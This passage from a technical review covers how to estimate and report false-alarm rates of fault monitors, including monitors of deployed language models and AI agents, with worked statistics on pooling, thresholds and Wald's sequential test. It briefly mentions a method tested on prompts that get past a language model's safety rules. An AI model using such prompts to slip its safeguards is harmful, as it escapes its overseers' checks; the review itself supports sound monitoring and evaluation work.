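Evaluators can check their method by comparing two samples from the same model. There is no true difference to find, so a method that reports one in much more than 5% of such comparisons is underestimating the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, includes this test.

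### Partial pooling

A model with no false alarms in 20 runs has probably been lucky as well as good. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each model's estimate towards the group average. It works like the beta prior for a single model, except that the whole group's results determine the prior.

Suppose seven models raise 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 false alarms in 20 runs each, an average of 10%. If the prior is worth 20 runs at that average rate, it adds two alarms and 18 clean runs to each model's results:

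| False alarms in 20 runs | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between the best and worst models halves. In a full analysis, the spread of the results determines how much weight the prior gets. Here the seven counts have a variance of 1.7, and chance alone would produce about 1.8. The data are therefore no evidence that the models differ, and a full analysis would move the estimates even closer to 10%.

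Partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets any of the models apart. If one model is very different, the method pulls its estimate in the wrong direction. A detector with eight false alarms in 20 runs would get an estimate of 25% from the same prior, which is too low if its true rate is 40%. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts too.

The same approach can handle related cases. Llewellyn and Gray group prompts with similar meanings and estimate the groups' rates together (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*). In tests of how well models resist attacks, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. For false alarms, evaluators could group healthy systems that share harmless conditions.

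### Testing the clean cases most likely to cause alarms

When false alarms are rare, most clean cases give the evaluator little information. Importance-weighted sampling tests more of the cases that look likely to cause an alarm, then corrects for the imbalance by weighting each result by 1/π, where π is the case's probability of entering the sample.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 clean cases that look suspicious and 99,000 that look ordinary, and the evaluator tests 500 of each. Each suspicious case tested represents two in the collection, and each ordinary case tested represents 198. If the detector flags 100 suspicious cases and one ordinary case, the estimated number of false alarms is 100 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 398, a rate of 0.4%. Without weights, the rate would appear to be 10.1%. But about half of the weighted estimate comes from the single ordinary case, and flagging one more would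 have raised the rate to 0.6%.

In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for detecting money laundering. One of their collections has about a million simulated transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and selected 2,502 clean ones, including every clean transaction that earlier detectors had scored as fairly suspicious. For detectors not used in the selection, the typical error in the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was at most 2.6 points. Sampling the clean cases uniformly gave errors of 4.4 to 7.4 points. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average, because they allow for possible false alarms among the many untested cases.

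The weighted counts are unbiased only if every clean case had a known chance of selection above zero and the detector's answers are fixed. If a language model's answers vary between runs, this adds noise that the weights don't account for. The method also saves little if the detector's false alarms fall on cases that looked ordinary. This is a real risk for language-model agents, since the scores used for selection usually come from a different kind of detector.

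### Subset simulation

Subset simulation can estimate very low false-positive rates for detectors that raise an alarm when a continuous score passes a threshold. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The evaluator draws many clean cases and finds the score that only the top 10% exceed, then makes small random changes to those top cases to produce a new set in which every case exceeds that score. The evaluator repeats this with each new set until the cutoff reaches the alarm threshold. If that takes exactly five steps, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

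Estimating a rate that low to within about 10% takes around ten million ordinary runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that subset simulation takes roughly 100,000. The paper's version of the method replaces a hand-designed score with one learned from a model's internal representations, so it can also work where nobody knows what to measure.

The method was tested on misread handwritten digits and on prompts that get past a language model's safety rules, not on false alarms. For the prompts, its estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. But the reference probabilities had a margin of error of about 28%, so the experiment can't confirm that the method is that accurate.

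Subset simulation can be applied to false alarms only with a score that rises steadily as a case gets closer to causing one. It also requires a way to generate new cases that remain free of faults and occur about as often as they would in practice. A statistical monitor of vibration or temperature may meet both conditions if engineers have a good simulator of the healthy machine. An agent that only answers yes or no gives no such score, and changing a healthy computer network at random could easily introduce a real fault.

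## Monitors that run continuously on healthy systems

A continuous monitor checks a running system repeatedly, so even a low false-positive rate per step adds up. At 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of 100 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

### From steps to episodes

The table applies the same formula to other rates and lengths.

| False-positive rate per step | Episode of 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
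|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |

To keep the rate at 5% per episode of 100 steps, a monitor can afford only one false alarm in about 1,950 steps.

Real steps are usually related, because a harmless oddity that misleads a monitor at one step is often still there at the next. This doesn't change the average number of alarmed steps per episode, which is the number of steps n times the rate per step p. It changes how many episodes share those alarms:

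share of episodes with an alarm = (n × p) / (average number of alarmed steps in an episode that has any)

With 100 steps per episode and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the average is 0.1 false alarms per episode. If false alarms come in runs of five within an episode, 2% of episodes contain one. If they fill every step of an affected episode, the share falls to 0.1%. The share is highest, at 10%, when no episode has more than one false alarm. Assuming that alarms are independent therefore gives a figure close to the maximum, and the same rate per step can correspond to a rate per episode anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

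The same arithmetic applies to days of operation. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) provide data for this in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a model at every step. In the largest experiment, OpenAI's Codex wrote 40 programs that play Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. An alarm calls the agent back to repair its program, and an episode counts as alarmed if the monitor raises an alarm at any step.

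They compared several monitors. Half of the programs contained checks that Codex wrote along with the rest of the code. A general monitor learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 healthy episodes of each program. Codex also wrote a separate monitor for each program on request. The table covers ten-day runs with one episode a day and no changes.

| Monitor | Alarm rate per episode | Runs with an alarm, if days were independent | Runs with an alarm, observed |
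|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 21% | 91% | 40% |
| General monitor | 3% | 26% | 25% |
| Monitor written on request | 0.8% | 8% | 5% |

Assuming independence works well for the general monitor but badly for the programs' own checks, probably because a few programs produced most of the alarms. This happened in another task, in which programs added and removed servers to keep up with demand. Five of 18 programs had a check that alarmed in 30% to 90% of healthy episodes. These five account for the overall rate of 17%, so that average doesn't describe what an operator would see with any one program.

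### Alarms per hour and the time to the first one

A false alarm rate per episode makes sense when episodes have a typical length. A monitor on a server runs with no natural end point, and over a long enough period almost any monitor will raise at least one false alarm. False alarms per hour is the better measure for such monitors, and the people who answer the alarms can also use it to estimate their workload.

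The time to the first false alarm matters more when one alarm has irreversible consequences, such as halting a long run. If steps are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait is 1,000 steps, but half of all first false alarms come within the first 693. Clustering lengthens the wait. A monitor that raises ten false alarms in one burst each day has the same hourly rate as one that spreads them out, but leaves much longer quiet periods.

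Cao and colleagues show that an early false alarm can leave a program without repair when it later fails. They replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments, allowing only one repair session in each. The game changed after the third day, and the program began to fail. In 24 of 61 deployments, the program's own checks used up the session on a false alarm before the change. The checks triggered the session after the change in 15 deployments and never triggered it in the other 22. On average, these deployments achieved 46% of the task success that the original program would have had without the change. If early false alarms had done no harm, the figure would have been 60%.

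Hourly or daily rates also show how uncertain the results of small tests are. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that its agent for industrial equipment raised one false alarm in 20 tests, and cautions that longer running on healthy data would have produced more. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.1% to 25%. In a plant that tested 1,000 sensor positions once a day, this would mean between one and about 250 false alarms a day. The signals were mostly but not all healthy, so there were fewer than 20 no-fault tests. Plant analysts consider fewer than 20% of existing systems' alarms informative, but that figure measures precision and can't be compared with a 5% false-positive rate.

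A proposed test procedure avoids this confusion by reporting time. *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) covers systems that monitor deployed language models for problems such as ungrounded or unsafe answers. It is an Internet-Draft, the format for proposing texts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft names the IETF's benchmarking group, but it is an individual draft by an independent author. Its file name contains the author's name, where a draft adopted by the group would have "ietf".

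To measure what the draft calls the False Detection Rate, testers freeze the monitor's settings, send steady traffic to the model without applying any fault, and record every alarm. They repeat this at each level of traffic and report the number of alarms and the length of the observation period. The draft forbids publishing how fast a monitor detects faults without also publishing its False Detection Rate. According to the draft, evidence builds up with requests rather than time, so an hourly rate at one level of traffic may not hold at another.

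The observation period must be at least as long as the total time under fault in the detection trials at that level of traffic. The draft's justification, that a shorter period understates the rate, isn't quite right, because a shorter period makes the estimate less precise without biasing it downwards. The rule also makes the test easiest for the fastest monitors, because testers remove each fault once the monitor has detected it. A monitor that needs one minute per fault would spend only five hours under fault in 300 trials. By the rule of three, five hours without a false alarm support a rate below 0.6 an hour, which could still mean 14 false alarms a day. A fixed period, based on the rate operators can tolerate, would be a better requirement.

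### Monitors that agents calibrated themselves

Cao and colleagues also tested whether agents can write monitors that raise few false alarms. The Codex agent that wrote each of the 40 Seaquest programs could run its program on up to ten healthy episodes, study the recordings and try out a monitor on them. The researchers then scored the monitors on 1,600 episodes of the unchanged game that the agents had not seen, 40 per monitor, and on 295 cases in which a change to the game made a program fail. Each case had ten episodes, and a monitor counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of them.

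| Instruction to the author | Failures missed | False alarms on unchanged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a monitor | 25% | 0.8% |
| Plain request, three times the budget and more reasoning | 26% | 1.5% |
| Plain request, with recorded examples of the program failing | 14% | 1.3% |
| Record every kind of object and the range of every number | 0% | 99.8% |
| The same, with a calibration requirement | 0% | 99.6% |

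Perfect detection is worthless in the last two rows, where the monitors alarm on nearly everything.

The calibration requirement was sensible, but every monitor written under it alarmed on at least 90% of the unchanged episodes in the evaluation. The researchers had predicted that it would bring false alarms down to 10% or less. It included a warning that ranges measured on a few episodes are too narrow. The author was to use only quantities whose ranges also held on healthy episodes set aside for the purpose, and to finish only when at least four such episodes raised no alarm. In every session, the author's final test, on a median of six of its own recordings, produced no alarm.

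The number of quantities monitored can explain the false alarms. Suppose a monitor records the lowest and highest values of one quantity over ten healthy episodes, then raises an alarm if the next value falls outside that range. If the next episode is also healthy, its value is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in a ranking of all 11 values. Two of those places are outside the range, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/11, or 18%. A monitor that tracks 20 unrelated quantities this way would raise a false alarm in about 98% of healthy episodes.

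But this doesn't explain the clean final tests. A monitor that alarms on 90% of healthy episodes would get through six new ones without an alarm about once in a million attempts, so six fresh episodes would have been enough to expose the problem. The sample was misleading mainly because it was no longer fresh. An author who finds an alarm on a recording can widen or delete the range responsible and test again on the same recording until no alarm is left. The clean result then reflects the edits and is very little help in predicting the next episode. Some systematic difference between the recordings and the evaluation episodes could also have contributed.

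The bounds for runs without a false alarm therefore apply only to runs that were not used to build or adjust the monitor. An evaluator needs healthy runs that the monitor's author never sees, and those runs become less informative each time someone uses them to improve the monitor.

A broad monitor can have few false alarms if its reference data are good enough. The general monitor also tracks many statistics, but it keeps only the ranges that hold in separate healthy episodes. With 20 reference episodes, it alarmed on about 3% of unchanged Seaquest episodes. The rate rose to 6% with ten reference episodes and 9% with five. The variety of the reference episodes also mattered. In the server task, the monitor raised false alarms in 18% of healthy episodes when its ten reference episodes resembled one another, but in only 1% when they covered the normal range of outcomes. The low rates did not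 carry over to Craftax, a survival game, where the same monitor alarmed on 68% of unchanged days even with 20 reference episodes.

### Unchanged episodes and harmless changes

All the false alarms so far came from episodes in which nothing had changed. But working systems change constantly, and most changes do no harm, so Cao and colleagues also counted an alarm as unnecessary if the program kept at least half of its original performance after a change. All 40 programs failed when divers began to swim away from the submarine. None failed when each torpedo hit earned 1,000 points instead of 20 to 90, so an alarm after that change would have called the agent unnecessarily.

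| Monitor in Seaquest | Alarms on failures | Alarms on harmless changes | Alarms on unchanged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| Monitor written on request | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Rule on the number of rescues | 93% | 11% | 5% |
| The program's own checks | 48% | 23% | 21% |

The last two rows cover only the programs with their own checks. The rule on rescues raises an alarm when the number of rescues in an episode falls below half of the program's normal average. In the first two columns, a monitor has to alarm in at least half of the ten episodes with a given change, while the last column counts single episodes.

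In Seaquest, the general monitor alarmed on nearly three quarters of the harmless changes, and in three of the four other tasks it alarmed on more than half. Only 36% of the Seaquest changes on which it alarmed had made the program fail, compared with 82% for the rule on rescues. The general monitor would still rank among the best in a conventional test on unchanged episodes, where its false-positive rate was 3%. It is good at detecting change, and a test whose healthy episodes are all unchanged can't distinguish that from detecting faults.

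Evaluators should therefore include harmless changes in the null condition and report them separately, because the average over both kinds of healthy case depends on how many of each the evaluator chose. The results also depend on the cutoff of half the original performance. Under that cutoff, a change that reduces a program's rescues by 40% counts as harmless, but some operators would want an alarm.

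Instructions also affect these rates. The standard instructions for the programs' own checks left out the fact that an alarm was the only way to call the agent back. When the researchers added a paragraph explaining this, the checks in new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. Their false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 10% on unchanged episodes and from 11% to 12% on episodes with harmless changes. The new programs included deadlines for making progress, which caused most of their false alarms.

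### Thresholds from healthy episodes

Many monitors produce a score at each step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If the aim is a certain false-alarm rate per episode, the threshold should be based on whole episodes. One method takes the most alarming score from each healthy episode and sets the threshold so that only the target share of these scores cross it. Each episode contributes only one score, so correlation between its steps doesn't distort the estimated false-alarm rate.

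*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses a version of this with a correction for small samples. If k of n healthy sequences would cause an alarm at a given threshold, the method accepts the threshold only if (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the target. For a target of 5%, k can be at most 4 with 100 healthy sequences, and no threshold qualifies with fewer than 19. This controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. A stricter version limits how often that happens but misses more faults. Both versions assume that future sequences resemble the calibration sample.

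Monitors often miss their target false alarm rate when healthy runs differ from those used for calibration. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes monitors that learn what healthy agent runs look like from the agent's text, its tool calls and the model's uncertainty about each word. Their thresholds are based on the highest score in each healthy run, usually with a target of 5% false alarms. In simulated data, the main monitor's actual rate was 4.4%. But after calibration on agents running on the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by agents on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It also distinguished failed Llama runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Recalibrating it on Llama runs restored most of its ability to tell them apart.

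Matching the baseline to the deployment doesn't always solve the problem. Dubey collected 30 runs without injecting any faults, at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Eleven runs failed on their own, three of them because the agent made up a count. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitors raised false alarms on 36% of healthy episodes. With their original calibration, they caught one of the three made-up counts, about as many as flagging 36% of runs at random would catch.

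Dubey attributes the 36% to the high temperature, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline had the same temperature. In a separate comparison, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 17% at a temperature of 0.2 (11 of 63 healthy runs) and 16% at 0.9 (6 of 38). A shortage of healthy runs for the baseline may have contributed to the 36%. All three rates are well above the usual 5% target, so the target is a poor guide to how the monitor performs on real agents.

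Dubey then preregistered a replication, fixing the design and analysis before collecting any data. The plan required at least ten made-up figures for any claim about detecting them. The 55 new runs contained two, so Dubey makes no such claim. The false-alarm rate was again 36%. If the denominator is the 25 healthy runs that Dubey mentions for this experiment, that is nine false alarms, with an exact interval from 18% to 57%.

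Without the rule, a report of "two out of two detected" would have looked impressive, even though a monitor that flags 36% of runs at random would flag both made-up figures about 13% of the time. The replication has too few faults to measure detection, but enough healthy runs to establish that false alarms were far too common.

Some failures can be caught without a baseline. Dubey also wrote fixed checks, such as one that recalculates an agent's reported total from the tool results it received. At the lower temperature, the checks caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11. Such checks work only where a program can determine the correct answer.

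### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Another response to changing conditions is to let the threshold move. The operator chooses a target alarm rate, and the monitor raises its threshold after each alarm and lowers it after each quiet step. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule of this kind:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α)

Here α is the target rate, η sets how fast the threshold adjusts, and e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten causes an alarm.

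Adding up the rule over T steps gives:

number of alarms − α × T = (final threshold − starting threshold) / η

If the threshold ends 2 units higher after 10,000 steps, the monitor raised 2 / 0.05 = 40 more alarms than the 1,000 expected, a rate of 10.4%. As long as the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run rate has to approach the target. This calculation holds for any sequence of scores, whether or not there are faults.

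The alarm rate therefore meets its target whether or not the system is healthy. On a healthy system, every alarm is false, so the false-positive rate per step is 10%. On a system with a constant fault, the monitor also settles at alarming on 10% of steps. In the long run, the detection rate per step equals the false-positive rate, as it would for a monitor that alarmed at random. Atarmla compares treating an on-target alarm rate as evidence of safety to treating a balanced ledger as proof that nobody stole anything.

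The monitor reacts to a sudden fault only for a while. If a fault raises all scores by δ, it causes about δ / η extra alarms in total. With η = 0.05 and a jump of two standard deviations, a fault causes about 40 extra alarms, whether it lasts a day or a year. By then the threshold has risen as much as the scores, and the alarm rate returns to 10%.

A slow fault is harder to notice. If scores rise by c per step, the alarm rate settles at α + c / η, no matter how far the scores have already risen. A rise of 0.0005 standard deviations per step gives an alarm rate of 11% instead of 10%, even though the scores are eight standard deviations too high after 16,000 steps. In one simulation, a slow fault of that final size never raised the recent alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden fault half as large raised it to 26%. The threshold fails to keep up only when scores rise by at least 0.045 standard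 deviations per step, and the monitor then alarms at almost every step.

A second detector can watch for small shifts in the alarm rate, but its margin of error must account for how the alarms are spaced. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the alarms are spaced more evenly than independent ones would be. Over 800 steps on a healthy system, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points for the alarm rate, but the true value is 0.40. Related runs usually increase the variance, but here it is about one seventh of the binomial value (the design effect). In 40 simulated runs, a detector with the correct margin always caught a drift that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, while one with the binomial margin never did. Neither raised a false alarm in fault-free runs.

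Detection also has a limit that adjusting the threshold cannot remove. Suppose operators require a monitor to tolerate harmless drifts of up to v per step in either direction. A fault that raises scores by 2v per step can coincide with a harmless drift that lowers them by v, so the scores rise by v per step, as they might on a healthy system. Atarmla proves that no detector using only these scores can then flag the fault more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. This is a worst case, and detection can be better if downward drifts are rare.

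These results come from proofs and simulations with a single score and random noise, so they don't show how often real AI monitors miss faults in this way. But they do imply a tradeoff for Dubey's experiments. A self-adjusting threshold would have brought the many false alarms after the switch from Qwen to Llama down to its target, but it would also have reduced the alarms to that level after a real fault that shifted the scores by the same amount. To measure how many faults such a monitor misses, testers have to inject faults at known times and include slow ones. Gaikwad's draft provides for gradual and intermittent faults as well as sudden ones.

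## How the number of probes changes the false-alarm rate

An agent that investigates a suspected fault chooses what to probe next and when to stop. Extra probes can raise its false-alarm rate if it uses them to look for new oddities, or lower the rate if it uses them to check an oddity it has already found.

### Probes that look for something odd

Suppose each probe of a healthy system has a 1% chance of an abnormal reading, the readings are independent, and the agent reports the first abnormal one as the fault. The chance of a false alarm after n probes is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula as for a monitor's episode.

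| Probes | 1% abnormal per probe | 5% abnormal per probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |

To keep the total at 1% over 20 probes, each probe could have only a 0.05% chance of misleading the agent.

Real probes differ a lot in how often their results are misleading. In the Bank dataset, existing processing flagged two components as slow in nearly every fault-free window. An agent that reports any slow component would raise a false alarm almost every time it checked either one in such a window, so the choice of probes can affect the false-alarm rate more than their number does.

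Probes are also harder to count than turns or tool calls. In FaulT-Bench, runs that used all 20 turns made 38 to 49 tool calls on average, depending on the agent, and a single call can contain several checks. Over the whole study, SADE averaged 16.6 calls per answered run, compared with 19.5 for ReAct and 22.1 for Claude Code, yet it raised the most false alarms on the original tickets. Its helper scripts combine several of the standard tools, so it may have checked more with fewer calls.

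### Probes that test a suspicion

Suppose the agent repeats any abnormal check twice and reports a fault only if both repeats are also abnormal. If the readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm from one check falls from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of a false alarm over 20 checks is then about one in 50,000. The repeats add only 0.4 probes on average to an investigation of a healthy system.

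The rule also misses more faults. A fault that shows up in 90% of readings would show up in all three only 73% of the time, and an intermittent one that shows up in half of readings would do so only 12.5% of the time. A looser rule, which needs at least one of the two repeats to be abnormal, would raise these figures to 89% and 38%. Its false-alarm rate over 20 checks would be about 0.4%.

Confirming readings help much less when they share an error. The table is based on the assumption that some misleading readings have a lasting cause and so recur at every repeat, while the rest are random.

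| Misleading readings with a lasting cause | False alarms over 20 checks, no confirmation | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 18% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 18% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| All | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If even a tenth of the misleading readings have a lasting cause, a second confirmation of the same kind is almost useless. The extra probe would be better used for a different kind of check.

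Most of the false alarms in FaulT-Bench had lasting causes. For example, a firewall rule that blocks traffic on purpose will still be there when the agent looks again, so it is more useful to check whether the rule explains the reported symptom. Repeating HolmesGPT's failed connection test in the Causely study would not have helped either, because the command-line tool was missing from its working directory. Dalal and colleagues counted 1.5 to 3.5 failed tool calls per run for Claude Code and Codex without the product, but essentially none for HolmesGPT, so a count of failed calls may not include a broken probe like this one.

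Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can also raise the false-alarm rate. If a model mistakes a particular harmless rule for a fault in 80% of its attempts, a majority vote over three attempts will be wrong about 90% of the time. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that they often reject correct designs. It recommends combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model repeatedly.

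Agents don't necessarily use extra probes well. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosed a simulated appliance, and a language-model judge classified their actions. The agents chose confirmatory actions in roughly half of all turns, but they generally didn't choose them strategically.

### Wald's sequential test

A confirmation rule sets the number of repeats in advance. The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, lets the readings determine when to stop. It compares two hypotheses, "healthy" and "faulty", by their likelihood ratio:

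likelihood ratio = probability of the readings if faulty / probability of the readings if healthy

The ratio starts at 1, and each independent reading multiplies it. Let α be the target false-alarm rate and β the target rate of missed faults. After each probe, the test does one of three things:

- It reports a fault if the ratio is at least (1 − β) / α.
- It reports no fault if the ratio is at most β / (1 − α).
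- Otherwise, it makes another probe.

The lower limit lets the test stop when the system looks healthy. Without one, an agent stops only when it finds a fault or runs out of turns.

If a probe looks abnormal 5% of the time on a healthy system and 50% of the time on a faulty one, an abnormal reading multiplies the likelihood ratio of faulty to healthy by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and a normal reading multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.526. With targets of 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper limit on the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and the lower limit is 0.10 / 0.99 = 0.101.

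| Readings so far | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two abnormal in a row at the start | 100 | Report a fault |
| Four normal in a row at the start | 0.077 | Report no fault |
| One abnormal, three normal | 1.5 | Continue |
| One abnormal, seven normal | 0.11 | Continue |
| One abnormal, eight normal | 0.059 | Report no fault |

On a healthy system, 81% of investigations end after four normal readings. If one of the first four readings is abnormal, the test needs eight normal readings to outweigh it.

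The average number of probes is easiest to estimate with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The natural logarithm of the ratio starts at 0 and has to reach 4.50 or −2.29. On a healthy system it changes by 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.64 = −0.49 per probe on average, and on a faulty one by 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* divides the average distance to the limits by the average change per probe:

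- healthy: (0.01 × 4.50 − 0.99 × 2.29) / −0.49 = about 4.5 probes
- faulty: (0.90 × 4.50 − 0.10 × 2.29) / 0.83 = about 4.6 probes

These are slight underestimates, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* (Causey, 1985) describes how to calculate exact figures for yes-or-no readings. In this example, counting every possible sequence gives averages of 5.2 and 5.8 probes, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 7.4%. A test with a fixed number of probes would need nine to meet both targets, so stopping early reduces the average number of probes by about 40%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other sequential test with error rates at least as low needs fewer probes on average, whether or not there is a fault.

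### How agents' probes break the assumptions

To set up the test, engineers need to know how often a probe looks abnormal when the system is healthy and when it is faulty. They can measure the healthy rate on no-fault runs, but the faulty rate differs from fault to fault. If a fault makes only 20% of readings abnormal, there is a 41% chance that the first four readings will all be normal and the test above will declare the system healthy. When the true rate lies between the two rates the test assumes, the test can also need more probes on average than a test with a fixed number of probes, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

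The readings also have to be independent if the test multiplies their ratios. Suppose 5% of healthy systems have a harmless oddity that makes every reading abnormal. The second reading adds no information, but the test multiplies by 10 again, reaches 100 and reports a fault. Its false-alarm rate is at least 5%, five times the target. If the ratio took the dependence into account, the two limits would still control the error rates, but the formula for the average number of probes would no longer hold.

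An agent may also change what it is looking for during an investigation, moving from a router port to a firewall rule and then to a name server. Each new suspicion starts a new test. If every test has a 1% false-alarm rate, 20 independent suspicions bring the chance of at least one false alarm back to 18%. To keep the whole investigation below 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.05%. This raises the upper limit in the example from 90 to 1,800, which takes at least four abnormal readings to reach instead of two.

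*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does not assume independence. In its method, a verifier scores an agent's run after each step. The method uses finished runs with known outcomes to estimate how many times more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It sets the alarm threshold from the highest value this ratio reaches in each successful run, similar to how monitor thresholds based on whole episodes are set.

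They tested their method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%. A simple rule that flagged a run whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failed runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. Their method caught 78% and flagged 31%. Setting the limit in the same way but with the verifier's raw scores caught only 36% and flagged 12%, so the learned ratio is worth using.

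A target false-alarm rate of 40% is far too high for most operators, and lower targets need more data. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, setting the limit takes at least 116 successful runs for a 5% target and 765 for a 1% target. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. It also has no lower limit that would let it accept a run before the run ends. That suits a monitor, but an agent investigating a healthy network has no natural end point, so it needs a rule for when to stop and report "no fault".

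*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop querying language models, which can stop with either answer. Before each query, the rule compares the expected error of answering now with the cost of another query plus the expected error afterwards. The paper assumes that answers about the same case are independent, but allows models to share a tendency to get certain cases wrong. The available models therefore limit accuracy, however many queries are made.

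Their rule counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If only 2% of systems are faulty, saying "no fault" without any query is wrong 2% of the time, so under the rule a query may not be worth making. For fault detection, the rule would have to give misses more weight.

### Limits that end an investigation early

A cap on the number of probes can stop an agent before it has enough evidence for either answer. The table shows how the worked example changes under different caps if the test gives no answer when it has reached neither limit.

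| Maximum probes | Healthy: false alarm | Healthy: "no fault" | Healthy: no answer | Faulty: detected | Faulty: missed | Faulty: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | 0% | 99.75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81% | 18% | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.3% | 92% | 7% | 0.5% |

The tightest limit on the number of probes halves the false-alarm rate, but only because the test rarely reaches a verdict. Some runs that would later have raised a false alarm end without a verdict, as do all the runs that would have correctly found no fault.

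With three probes, the false-positive rate among answered runs is 100%. The agent needs two abnormal readings to report a fault but four normal ones to rule it out, so three probes are too few to clear a healthy case, and any answer it gives on one is a false alarm. The same distortion could affect any agent that reports faults faster than it rules them out. It might explain part of Claude Code's high false-positive rate on the vaguest FaulT-Bench tickets, since about half of those runs ended without an answer.

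Forcing the test to give an answer at the probe limit only turns undecided cases into false alarms or missed faults. After four probes, a test that reports a fault whenever the ratio is above 1 would raise false alarms on 19% of healthy systems. A test that reports no fault unless the ratio has reached the upper limit would miss 63% of faults.

Unanswered runs can also make a worse result look better. Claude Code's false-positive rate among answered runs fell from 11% on the original false FaulT-Bench tickets to 7% when the tickets came from a non-technical reporter who was certain of the cause. But its share of unanswered runs rose from 8% to 17%, and the share of all runs in which it correctly reported no fault fell from 82% to about 77%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the false-positive rate alone would have looked like an improvement. Evaluators should report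 false alarms, correct "no fault" answers and non-answers as shares of all no-fault runs.

### Evidence from experiments

In the worked example, Wald's test needs slightly fewer probes on a healthy system than on a faulty one. The agents in the Causely study used many more probes on the healthy shop than on the faulty one. But the agents chose how long to search, so the study can't show whether the extra probes caused false alarms.

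FaulT-Bench can't show this either, because its three agents all had the same turn limit. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that three agents with a single limit can't represent the range of possible designs.

Experiments that vary the number of probes on the same no-fault cases are hard to find. The closest is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which compares how well Claude 5.5 models review code at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers, which is related to a probe budget but not the same. The study covers both false alarms and missed faults, using correct patches and wrong patches that pass a benchmark's usual tests but fail additional ones.

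Higher effort led to more rejections that correctly named the defect in a wrong patch. Most of the 27 false alarms that the study examined flagged behaviour that the official fix shares, which resembles the over-diagnosis in FaulT-Bench. Spread over three effort levels, these false alarms would average nine per level. Even a difference between 6 at one level and 12 at another could easily be chance, so the false alarms alone can reveal only a large effect of effort.

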